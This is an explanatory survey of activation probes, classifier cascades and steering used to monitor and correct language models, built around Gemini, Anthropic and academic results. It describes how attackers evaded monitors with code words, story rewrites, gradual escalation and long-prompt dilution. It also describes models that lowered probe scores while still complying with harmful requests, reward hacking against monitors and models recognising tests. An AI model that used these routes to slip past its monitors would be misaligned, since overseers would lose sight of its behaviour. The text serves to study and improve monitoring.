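Suppose a service receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful, and a monitor for harmful requests has the same error rates as this probe. (The probe itself detects high-stakes conversations, which are more common than harmful ones.) The monitor catches 43 of the 100 harmful requests. It also flags 1 per cent of the 999,900 harmless requests, or 9,999, so only about one in 234 flagged requests is harmful.

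Switching to the best language model would raise the number caught to 55 and leave the 9,999 false alarms unchanged. For half of the probe's alarms to be real, its false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.004 per cent. A company that blocked every flagged request would therefore wrongly block thousands of people to stop a few dozen. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither their probes nor most of the language models could work alone in that role.

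A cascade reduces the effect of the probe's false alarms on users. The probe passes the requests it flags to a slower, more accurate model, and only that model's verdict affects the user. Suppose a looser threshold lets the probe catch 80 of every 100 harmful requests but makes it flag 10 per cent of harmless ones. Suppose the second model then catches 90 per cent of the harmful requests it sees and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

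| Probe's threshold | Harmful requests passed on | Harmless requests passed on | Harmful requests caught | Final false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (1% false positives) | 43 | 9,999 | 39 | 100 |
| Loose (10% false positives) | 80 | 99,990 | 72 | 1,000 |

With the strict threshold, more than a quarter of the final alarms are real, and the second model processes only 1 per cent of the traffic. But it never receives the 57 requests that the probe missed. The loose threshold catches many of them, but it requires ten times as much computing and raises ten times as many false alarms. The example also assumes that the two detectors' errors are independent. If the second model tends to flag the same harmless requests as the probe, the cascade will raise more false alarms than the table shows.

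McKenzie and colleagues instead sent a second model the cases whose probe scores were closest to the median, where the probe seemed least certain, and averaged the two scores. The probe and a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which checked 40 per cent of the cases, together did as well as the Llama model did alone on all of them. However, half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the median fell near the boundary between the two classes. In live traffic where one request in 10,000 is harmful, the median request is harmless, so the same rule would send ordinary requests to the second model and give the most suspicious ones no second check.

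### Why long prompts defeated the Gemini probes

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training prompts were short, but Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens. To test the probes on long prompts, the team placed harmful requests before, after or between entire code repositories.

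A probe scores each token, and the monitor has to combine these scores into one verdict. The simplest method is to average them. Suppose an average above 0 raises an alarm, and a harmful request has 50 tokens that each score 4. Alone, the request averages 4 and raises the alarm. If 100,000 tokens of ordinary code follow, each scoring −1, the average falls to almost −1 and the monitor misses the request.

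An attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others. With $y_j$ as the hidden state of token $j$ after a small neural network has transformed it, and $q$ and $v$ as learned vectors, its score is

$$f = \frac{\sum_j e^{q^\top y_j}\,(v^\top y_j)}{\sum_j e^{q^\top y_j}}.$$

(The team used several such pairs of vectors, called heads, and added up the results.) Even if each harmful token in the example had 100 times the weight of a code token, the 50 harmful tokens would have a total weight of 5,000, compared with 100,000 for the code tokens. The weighted average would be about −0.76, still below the threshold.

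The team's first remedy, MultiMax, takes the highest token score for each head, so extra code can't dilute it:

$$f = \sum_{h}\max_j\, v_h^\top y_j.$$

But each additional harmless token is another chance of a high score, just as each extra check in a robot monitor is another chance of a false alarm. Their second remedy takes an attention-weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest. In the example, a harmful passage still scores 4, while a single token scoring 4 among nine that score −1 averages only −0.5 if the weights are equal.

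| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.8% |
| Ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
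| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The window probe performs nearly as well as an attention probe trained on long prompts, although the attention probe took 22 times the resources to train. An automated search through about 2,500 designs also found probes that resemble MultiMax. But pooling was only part of the problem. A MultiMax probe with twice as many heads flagged 82 per cent of long harmless prompts, so small changes in design can make a monitor unusable.

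Other kinds of attack remained difficult to detect. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote harmful requests as stories, the window probe missed 42 per cent of them and the prompted Flash model missed 21 per cent. In conversations that turned malicious gradually, the probe missed 26 per cent and Flash missed 14 per cent. The probe did better on harmless questions that resembled attacks, such as those a security professional might ask. It flagged 7 per cent of the short ones, compared with 14 per cent for Flash.

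Kramár and colleagues combined the errors into one score that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. In their results, one variant of the window probe had a weighted error of 2.50 per cent, higher than Flash's 2.04 and Pro's 2.21, although they write that it outperformed all the language models. The probes perform nearly as well as the language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

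The cascade uses the probe's classification when the probe's score is very low or very high, and sends all other prompts to Flash. With about 8 per cent of prompts going to Flash, the cascade had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the uncertainty ranges mostly overlap.

Kramár and colleagues report that their work informed the probes Google has since deployed against cyberattack misuse in Gemini products. The published error rates come from test sets rather than live traffic, so they don't show how often the deployed probes raise false alarms. The experiments also cover only prompts. A probe that reads only the prompt can't use evidence that first appears in the model's reply.

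### Anthropic's probe and classifier

Anthropic's system, which targets chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, checks the reply as well as the prompt. Its earlier classifiers examined the two separately, and attackers exploited this by using the prompt to set up code words for the reply. In one kind of attack, the model called chemical reagents "food flavorings", which looks harmless to anyone who hasn't read the prompt. The newer "exchange" classifiers read each reply together with its prompt.

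In Anthropic's 2025 experiments with monitors that require less computation, the best method added one layer's worth of computation and slightly outperformed a separate classifier that added about 25 per cent. The 2026 system instead uses a linear probe that reads every layer at once and scores each token as the model generates it. However, the training labels cover whole exchanges, and a harmful exchange may open with several harmless paragraphs. Labelling every token in such an exchange "harmful" would train the probe to score those paragraphs as harmful too.

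Cunningham and colleagues deal with this in two steps. They average the scores over the latest 16 tokens to get $\bar z_t$, which smooths out brief spikes. Then they weight the loss at each position by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}}}.$$

If one passage scores −3 and another scores 3, the second gets 99.75 per cent of the weight. The probe can therefore give the harmless opening of a harmful exchange a low score with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises any high score, which is appropriate because a single flag can block the rest of the reply.

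On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe did almost as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the two detectors' scores worked much better than using either alone. Their scores were also less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, which suggests that they make partly different mistakes, as they must for a cascade to work well.

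In the final system, the probe sends suspicious exchanges to the Haiku classifier, and the verdict is a weighted average of the two scores:

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic for a month from 1 December 2025. This was a shadow deployment, in which a monitor scores real requests without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5 per cent of the traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05 per cent.

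Teams of paid attackers also tried to break each version. In the table, an attack counts as a serious breach if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious breaches | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
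| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last system uses much less compute than the third, and simple arithmetic explains most of the reduction. In the third system, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the larger one and read all the traffic, while the larger one read about 10 per cent. Together they used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything. Replacing the small classifier with a probe that uses almost no compute, and passing 5.5 per cent of traffic to the larger classifier, reduces this to about 0.055, roughly an eighth as much. Anthropic's reported 40-fold reduction compares the last system with the second, and part of that gain came from newer models and better engineering. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates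 that the last system would add roughly 1 per cent to total compute if it ran on Claude Opus 4 traffic.

The evidence that the probe also made the system safer is much weaker. At the third system's breach rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 breaches on average, and would produce one or none almost half the time. Even at the first system's rate, there would be one or none about 12 per cent of the time. The refusal rate of 0.05 per cent, or 500 per million requests, doesn't show that the system was safer either, because it doesn't measure how many of the refused requests were harmful or how many harmful requests got through.

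Anthropic argues that attackers find it harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its output. But McKenzie and colleagues point out that targeted attacks can fool linear probes, although these attacks often require access to the model's weights.

### Turning activations into text

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) argues that monitors of internal states have become more urgent because models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Anthropic found this in Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

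The natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced in May, describes a model's internal states in words. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, $V$, receives a hidden state $h$ and writes a description of it. The second, $R$, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the hidden state. Training reduces the average error

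$$\lVert h - R(V(h))\rVert^2.$$

If the description leaves out something important, the second copy can't rebuild the state well. To get readable text, the team first trained both copies on summaries of documents written by Claude Opus 4.5. The finished autoencoders recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the hidden states, compared with none for always guessing the average state.

The tool has helped to explain real failures. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The tool's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model replied, which led the team to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. In a separate test, an automated investigator had to discover the hidden motive of a model that Anthropic had trained to misbehave, without access to the training data. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language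 Autoencoders* (2026), the investigator succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the tool and less than 3 per cent without it.

The descriptions can also be used to make steering vectors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a prompt in which the user asked for an odd number but even numbers earned a reward. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, reconstructed a hidden state from each version, and added the difference to the model's own state. The model then chose odd numbers more often than it did when they added a random vector. This suggests that the descriptions capture something that affects the output, at least in this example, although the behaviour was sensitive to small changes in the prompt.

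The descriptions contain many false statements. One mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. The error rate stayed roughly constant during training, even as the reconstructions improved. Broad themes were more reliable than details. For example, a description of a text on Korean history might correctly identify the dynasty but name a source that is not in the text. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

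Investigators can check a claim about the prompt by reading the prompt, but they can't check a claim about what the model believes that way. The team therefore tests whether the descriptions change as expected. For example, the descriptions suggested that the model recognised a test on 26 per cent of problems in a standard coding benchmark, compared with less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. This is good evidence that the two settings differ, but the 26 per cent figure does not measure how often the model believes it is being tested.

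The tool takes too much compute to run on everything. It writes up to about 500 tokens for each hidden state, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation could take five million tokens of output. A company could use it on a few positions in conversations that a monitor needing less compute has already flagged.

Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors built on tools that translate activations into text, but that the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The details these tools invent are one good reason for caution, since they could lead a monitor to raise an alarm about a thought the model never had. A monitor could also miss a thought that the description left out. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) similarly describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

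### Do the deployed monitors cover images and audio?

There are no published results on images or audio for any deployed monitor described here. Kramár and colleagues tested text and code, and Cunningham and colleagues tested written exchanges about weapons. Neither team discloses whether its production probe also scores other kinds of input, although Gemini accepts images and audio and Claude accepts images. Lindsey's account of Anthropic's newer monitors leaves this unclear too.

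A probe could score image and audio tokens without a design change, but its error rates might be very different than on text. Gan and colleagues' detector, when trained only on harmless text, flagged more than a quarter of harmless images. If a probe did the same, a cascade would send those images to the second model and lose much of its savings in computation. A second model that reads only text also could not check what the images show.

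## Can a monitor's signal guide a targeted change?

A probe can show that something is wrong, while a different direction often does better at changing the output. That suggests a system with two parts, in which the probe decides when to act and a separately chosen vector makes the change:

$$\tilde h = \begin{cases} h + \alpha v & \text{if } w^\top h > \theta,\\ h & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

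Here $w$ holds the probe's weights, $\theta$ is its threshold and $v$ is the steering vector. Most steering experiments steer every input. For instance, the Alomana team's vector, made by tilting a detection direction 15 degrees towards refusal, acted on questions about both real and invented places. A gate should avoid steering inputs that the model already handles well. It mostly does so in the next two experiments, though a gate that ignores the hidden state sometimes works just as well.

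### Which errors turn into abstentions?

Sadeghi and Becker tested the idea on 4,000 short factual questions from the PopQA dataset, using the same three models as in their other experiments. The prompt allowed "I don't know" as an answer. Each model gave a main answer and then five more with some randomness in the choice of words. An error counted as confident if at least four of the five extra answers repeated the main one. It counted as uncertain if at most two did and none of the six answers was correct.

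The steering vector is the mean difference between questions with no correct answer among the six and questions with at least one. The models abstained on more than half of all questions, and most of the first group are abstentions, so the vector mainly points from "will answer correctly" to "will abstain". The table shows how many percentage points steering added to the abstention rate. The random push had the same side effect on neutral text.

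| Group of questions | LLaMA | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors | +44 | +30 | +18 |
| Uncertain errors, random push | +7 | +9 | +1 |
| Confident errors | +5 | +4 | +2 |
| Correct answers | +7 | +3 | +1 |

Pushing the model along the "unknown" vector changes uncertain errors easily but hardly affects confident ones. Part of this difference is not specific to the concept "unknown", because a stronger random push also affected uncertain errors far more than confident ones. The vector does produce more abstentions than a random push for the same disturbance.

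Steering rarely corrected wrong answers, even when the model could reach the right one. In a further group of questions, the main answer was wrong but at least one of the five extra answers was right. Steering corrected 11, 3 and 3 per cent of these main answers in the three models, and a random push corrected 6, 6 and 9 per cent. The groups contain only 33 to 71 questions, so the differences amount to a few answers either way. A push towards "unknown" carries no information about the right answer, and the few corrections probably came from questions where the model was almost evenly split between answers and any push could change its choice.

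### Does the gate protect correct answers?

Without a gate, steering replaced 80 of LLaMA's 180 uncertain errors with abstentions and lost 63 of its 845 correct answers. The loss of correct answers looks smaller as a percentage because LLaMA gave far more correct answers than uncertain errors.

Sadeghi and Becker then steered only the questions that a probe flagged before the model started to answer. They set the threshold so that the probe would flag about a tenth of the questions the model answers correctly. For comparison, they built a gate that needs no hidden states and uses the entropy of the first answer token,

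$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v),$$

which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens $v$.

| Model | Uncertain errors replaced: no gate / probe / entropy | Correct answers lost: no gate / probe / entropy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 80 / 52 / 72 | 63 / 21 / 29 |
| Qwen | 37 / 31 / 28 | 14 / 4 / 6 |
| Gemma | 60 / 57 / 59 | 5 / 4 / 4 |

The standard, set in advance, required a gate to keep at least 80 per cent of the gain on uncertain errors and to at least halve the loss of correct answers. The probe gate met it only in Qwen. In LLaMA it saved 42 correct answers but gave up too many abstentions, and in Gemma there were almost no lost correct answers to save. The entropy gate met the standard only in LLaMA, so neither gate is better overall.

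A developer could also protect correct answers by steering more weakly. At a strength that lost as many correct answers as probe-gated steering, ungated steering raised abstention on uncertain errors by 25, 12 and 15 points in the three models. Gated steering raised it by 29, 25 and 17 points, so it did better in all three, but by a wide margin only in Qwen.

The ungated push was applied to every confident error and changed few of them, so a better gate wouldn't fix them. Fixing them requires a different action, such as looking up the answer, and a signal that identifies them. The probe flagged confident errors less often than uncertain ones, and it was no better than the entropy at distinguishing the two kinds of error.

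### Steering on ambiguous pictures

A vision-language model asked "What is the man holding?" about a photograph of several men should ask which man is meant or answer for each one. These models tend to pick one man and answer. In *AmbiSteer*, Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) tried to change this in three models with about eight billion parameters. They used one set of questions for asking for clarification and another for listing the possibilities.

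The steering vector is the mean difference in activations between responses that address a question's ambiguity and responses that commit to one reading. As a probe, it distinguished the two kinds of response with at least 99.2 per cent accuracy at the steered layers. But steering with it had little effect on its own. On ambiguous questions, Qwen3-VL asked for clarification 3 per cent of the time with steering alone, 44 per cent with a written instruction alone and 92 per cent with both.

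The combination also made the models ask for clarification or list possibilities on 66.3 per cent of the clear questions, where a direct answer was best. Riedler and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on Qwen3-VL's hidden state at the end of the prompt to predict whether a question was ambiguous. The push is towards the cautious behaviour if the classifier predicts that the question is ambiguous, and away from it otherwise. All three models use the same classifier, so for two of them the monitor's signal comes from another model's hidden states.

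| Method | Questions handled appropriately |
|---|---|
| Instruction only | 61.6% |
| Instruction and steering | 59.0% |
| Instruction and steering, sign chosen at random | 56.2% |
| Instruction and steering, sign chosen by classifier | 77.0% |
| Instruction and steering, sign chosen by true label | 87.7% |

These are averages over the three models and both sets of questions. Ungated steering was slightly worse than the instruction alone, so all of the benefit depends on the classifier. One could measure how much the steering itself adds by having the classifier switch the written instruction on and off without any steering.

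The share of clear questions that got an unneeded clarification or list fell to 17 per cent. Up to 3.8 per cent of responses became repetitive. For each model, a person also checked 50 responses to ambiguous questions from the listing task. Between 26 and 31 listed the possibilities and described them correctly, and another 9 to 16 listed them but got facts about the image wrong. The check covered only steered responses, so it can't show how many of those errors steering caused.

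The main source of error differs between the two tasks. On the clarification questions, the classifier was 77 per cent accurate, and its mistakes accounted for at least 72 per cent of the remaining behavioural errors in every model, so improving the classifier would help. On the listing questions it was 94 per cent accurate, and most errors occurred even though it had chosen the right sign for the intervention, so the intervention itself is what would need improving.

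Steering one behaviour can also change others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured these side effects across 67 behaviours in three language models and found that they are common and often asymmetric. For example, steering behaviour A may strengthen B even though steering B weakens A. A steering direction for A and a probe for B were enough to forecast the effect on B before any steering, so a system that monitors with probes can also use them to predict the side effects of a planned change.

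Sometimes steering works, but there is no automatic signal to switch it on. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) describes a robot that recovers from wrong turns when steering makes it reason in words before it moves. Without steering, it reasoned in 3 per cent of cases in unfamiliar-looking scenes. Steering raised this to between 20 and 100 per cent, depending on strength, while random vectors had no such effect. In trials with a physical robot, however, a human operator had to notice each failure and switch the steering on.

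### What does a monitor that guides edits have to get right?

A yes-or-no signal is enough for a gate, but a system that adjusts the strength of its intervention also requires a measure of how far the model is from the desired state. *ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) divides such a system into an observer that estimates the model's state, a controller that chooses an action based on that estimate, and the intervention itself.

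Let $z(h)$ be the true quantity and $\hat z(h)$ the observer's estimate, and suppose both are linear:

$$z(h) = b_T + \beta_T^\top h, \qquad \hat z(h) = b_E + \beta_E^\top h.$$

From a starting state $h_0$, the intervention can move the model only along certain directions $d$. The estimate is right at every state it can reach exactly when

$$\hat z(h_0) = z(h_0) \quad\text{and}\quad (\beta_T - \beta_E)^\top d = 0 \text{ for every allowed } d.$$

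If a monitor weights three numbers in a hidden state and the edits change only the first two, a wrong weight on the third does no harm as long as the estimate is right before the edits. A wrong weight on the first does harm because the edits change that number. AUROC doesn't measure whether the starting estimate is right or whether the weights on the edited numbers are. For example, a good detector may give a noisy direction little weight and then underestimate how far an edit along that direction has moved the model.

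Suppose a controller is set to bring a quantity's true value to 1. It edits repeatedly along one direction, in proportion to the gap between the observer's estimate and 1, and each edit halves that gap. The estimate starts at 0 when the true value is 0.2, but it changes by the correct amount after each edit.

| Edits made | Observer's reading | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
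| 2 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 1.075 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 1.199 |

The true value was nearly right after two edits, but the controller kept editing because the observer's reading was still too low. After ten edits, the reading is almost at the target, but the true value has overshot by 0.2. Further edits don't help because the controller acts on the error in the reading, which is now almost zero.

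Erramilli derives the true error $e_T$ after $T$ edits for the general case:

$$e_T = \big[\,p^T - \rho\,(1-p^T)\,\big]\,\hat e_0 - m_0.$$

$\hat e_0$ is the error reported at the start (1 in the example), $p$ is the share that remains after each edit (0.5), and $m_0$ is the initial gap between the true value and the reading (0.2). The term with $\rho$ covers edits whose real effect differs from the one the observer expects. If the real effect is 20 per cent larger than expected, then $\rho = 0.2$ and the overshoot doubles to about 0.4.

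If the edit changes the reading but not the true quantity, $\rho$ is −1 and the true error stays at its initial 0.8, even though the observer's output indicates success. Something similar may explain why Bhardwaj and colleagues couldn't steer π0.5 along their progress probe's direction.

The formula is exact only for linear systems with no limit on the size of an edit. Erramilli tested it on twelve small transformers in which each edit passed through a further nonlinear layer. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.95 with the actual final errors and had the right sign in 96 per cent of conditions. The transformers had two layers and the target was known in advance, so the result may not hold for a large language model.

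Accurate predictions can also lead to poor choices if they are of the wrong quantity. In GPT-2, Erramilli looked for sets of attention heads whose removal would reduce the model's preference for the correct name by one logit. One set might reduce it by one on every prompt, while another alternates between zero and two. Both average one logit, but only the first meets the target each time. A predictor trained on the expected miss from that target chose sets with 18.5 per cent less error than one trained on average effects. When the target was only half a logit, though, the first predictor's choices were 46 per cent worse than leaving the model alone, so a controller should include making no change among its options.

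### A perfect detector with a limited budget

Monitors also guide actions outside the model, such as blocking a request or sending it to a reviewer. Erramilli tested this with paired requests to a workspace assistant. Both requests in a pair asked for the same operation on the same resource, but only one had permission. A fixed policy blocked the 10 per cent of requests with the highest scores and sent the next 10 per cent for review. Half of the requests were violations, so the policy could act on at most two fifths of the violations. Unauthorised deletions counted as more serious than unauthorised reads.

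| Score used to rank the requests | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Type of operation only | 3.176 |
| Probe for violations | 3.334 |
| Probe × severity | 2.155 |
| Text classifier × severity | 2.032 |
| Model's own output scores × severity | 1.744 |
| True violation × severity | 1.740 |

The probe on Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states separated violations from permitted requests with an AUROC of 1.000, but it led to a higher loss than a score with no information about permission. Suppose an unauthorised read causes a loss of 1 and scores 0.99, an unauthorised deletion causes a loss of 10 and scores 0.98, and the budget covers only one of them. Ranking by the probe's score selects the read. Multiplying each score by the loss gives 0.99 for the read and 9.8 for the deletion, which selects the deletion. In the experiment, this weighting cut the loss by about a third, although it lowered the AUROC to 0.954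 because some permitted but risky operations now ranked above minor violations.

The output scores did even better, so the probe was unnecessary here. Activations were more useful in a second test, in which monitors looked for backdoors in computer programs. Erramilli simulated traffic in which 1 per cent of programs had a backdoor and reviewers could check 2 per cent. Of about 15 backdoors, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B missed 2.7 on average, a text classifier 9.1 and a basic prompted monitor 11.9. That probe worked best when the prompt did not ask the model to judge the code. But a probe on Qwen3.5-9B did better when the prompt did ask, missing 2.0 backdoors instead of 6.6.

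Erramilli proposes four checks before anyone claims that an internal signal helps:

1. See whether the model's output already suffices, using the full set of output probabilities and not one sampled answer.
2. Train a classifier on the input alone, with the same labels, and see whether it matches the probe.
3. Test whether the signal is still there when the prompt doesn't ask the model for a verdict.
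4. Test the monitor under the policy it will serve, with the expected share of attacks, the real budget and the real cost of each kind of mistake.

The PopQA experiment shows why the first check is useful, because the entropy of one token worked about as well as the probe as a gate. All four checks test the signal, so a steering vector needs separate tests that compare it with steering in random directions and with no steering.

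### Does the signal survive when the model changes?

A gate and a steering vector are built for one version of a model. When Sadeghi and Becker transferred the PopQA system's probe and steering vector to another model, the probe kept 89 to 96 per cent of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe, while the steering vector kept only 30 to 79 per cent of the effect on uncertain errors. A developer who upgrades a model may therefore find that the monitor still works but the correction doesn't.

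Training can also move the hidden states, as it did when Chua and colleagues coupled harm and refusal. This risk is greater when the probe's own score is the training target, because a model can lower the score without improving its behaviour.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, reduced this risk by running the probes on a frozen copy of the model. They studied false claims in long answers by Gemma-3-12B. One pair of probes finds factual claims and flags those that are probably false. The model then has to keep, retract or correct each flagged claim, and two other probes score the retractions and corrections. Those scores are part of the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. During training, the reward probes read the frozen copy's hidden states as it processes the new text, so the model can't increase its reward merely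 by shifting its own hidden states.

The complete system, which also picked the best of 32 attempts at each correction, produced 58 per cent fewer false claims than the original model. Ten points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place, and 13 from retractions and corrections of flagged claims. The other 35 came from inserting the corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The untrained model with the same monitor and inserted corrections made roughly 31 per cent fewer false claims, so about half the benefit didn't require the reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro both labelled the training data and graded the results, so any blind spot it has would affect both.

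The reward probes still worked after training, selecting equally good corrections whether they read the trained model's hidden states or the frozen copy's. The monitoring probes, which were not part of the reward, flagged 56 per cent of the false claims in the trained model's answers, and 85 per cent of the claims they flagged were false.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) took the riskier route of training the model directly on probe scores from its own hidden states. For each token of a reply, with a single probe, the loss is

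$$\max(0,\; 1 + z(h)),$$

where a positive score $z(h)$ indicates harm or dishonesty. The loss is zero once the score is −1 or lower. With a fixed probe, the loss fell to zero while the models kept complying with harmful requests. The hidden states had crossed the probe's boundary and the behaviour had stayed. When the researchers refitted the probe after every training step, harmful replies became much less common. In a separate experiment on honesty, Qwen3-14B's score on a test of lying under pressure rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe.

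Probes fitted from scratch to the trained models had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harm and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, close to the values before training. This shows that the models still contained the information, but a developer who kept using the original probe could have missed the harmful replies. The new probes were tested on labelled replies from the same datasets used to fit them, so the results are weaker evidence that they would catch new kinds of harmful reply from the trained model.

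In the harm experiment, the trained models explicitly refused at most 1 per cent of harmful requests. Many of their replies were garbled instead, and others changed the subject. For example, a request for bomb-making instructions produced a recipe for chicken fajitas. The probe penalised harmful content without specifying what a good reply would be. Replies in the honesty experiment stayed coherent.

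The training method also matters. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) found that ordinary linear probes remained usable when the model learned from preferences between pairs of replies, or when the researchers could retrain the probe. More generally, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that a monitor's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it works once the model is rewarded for avoiding detection.
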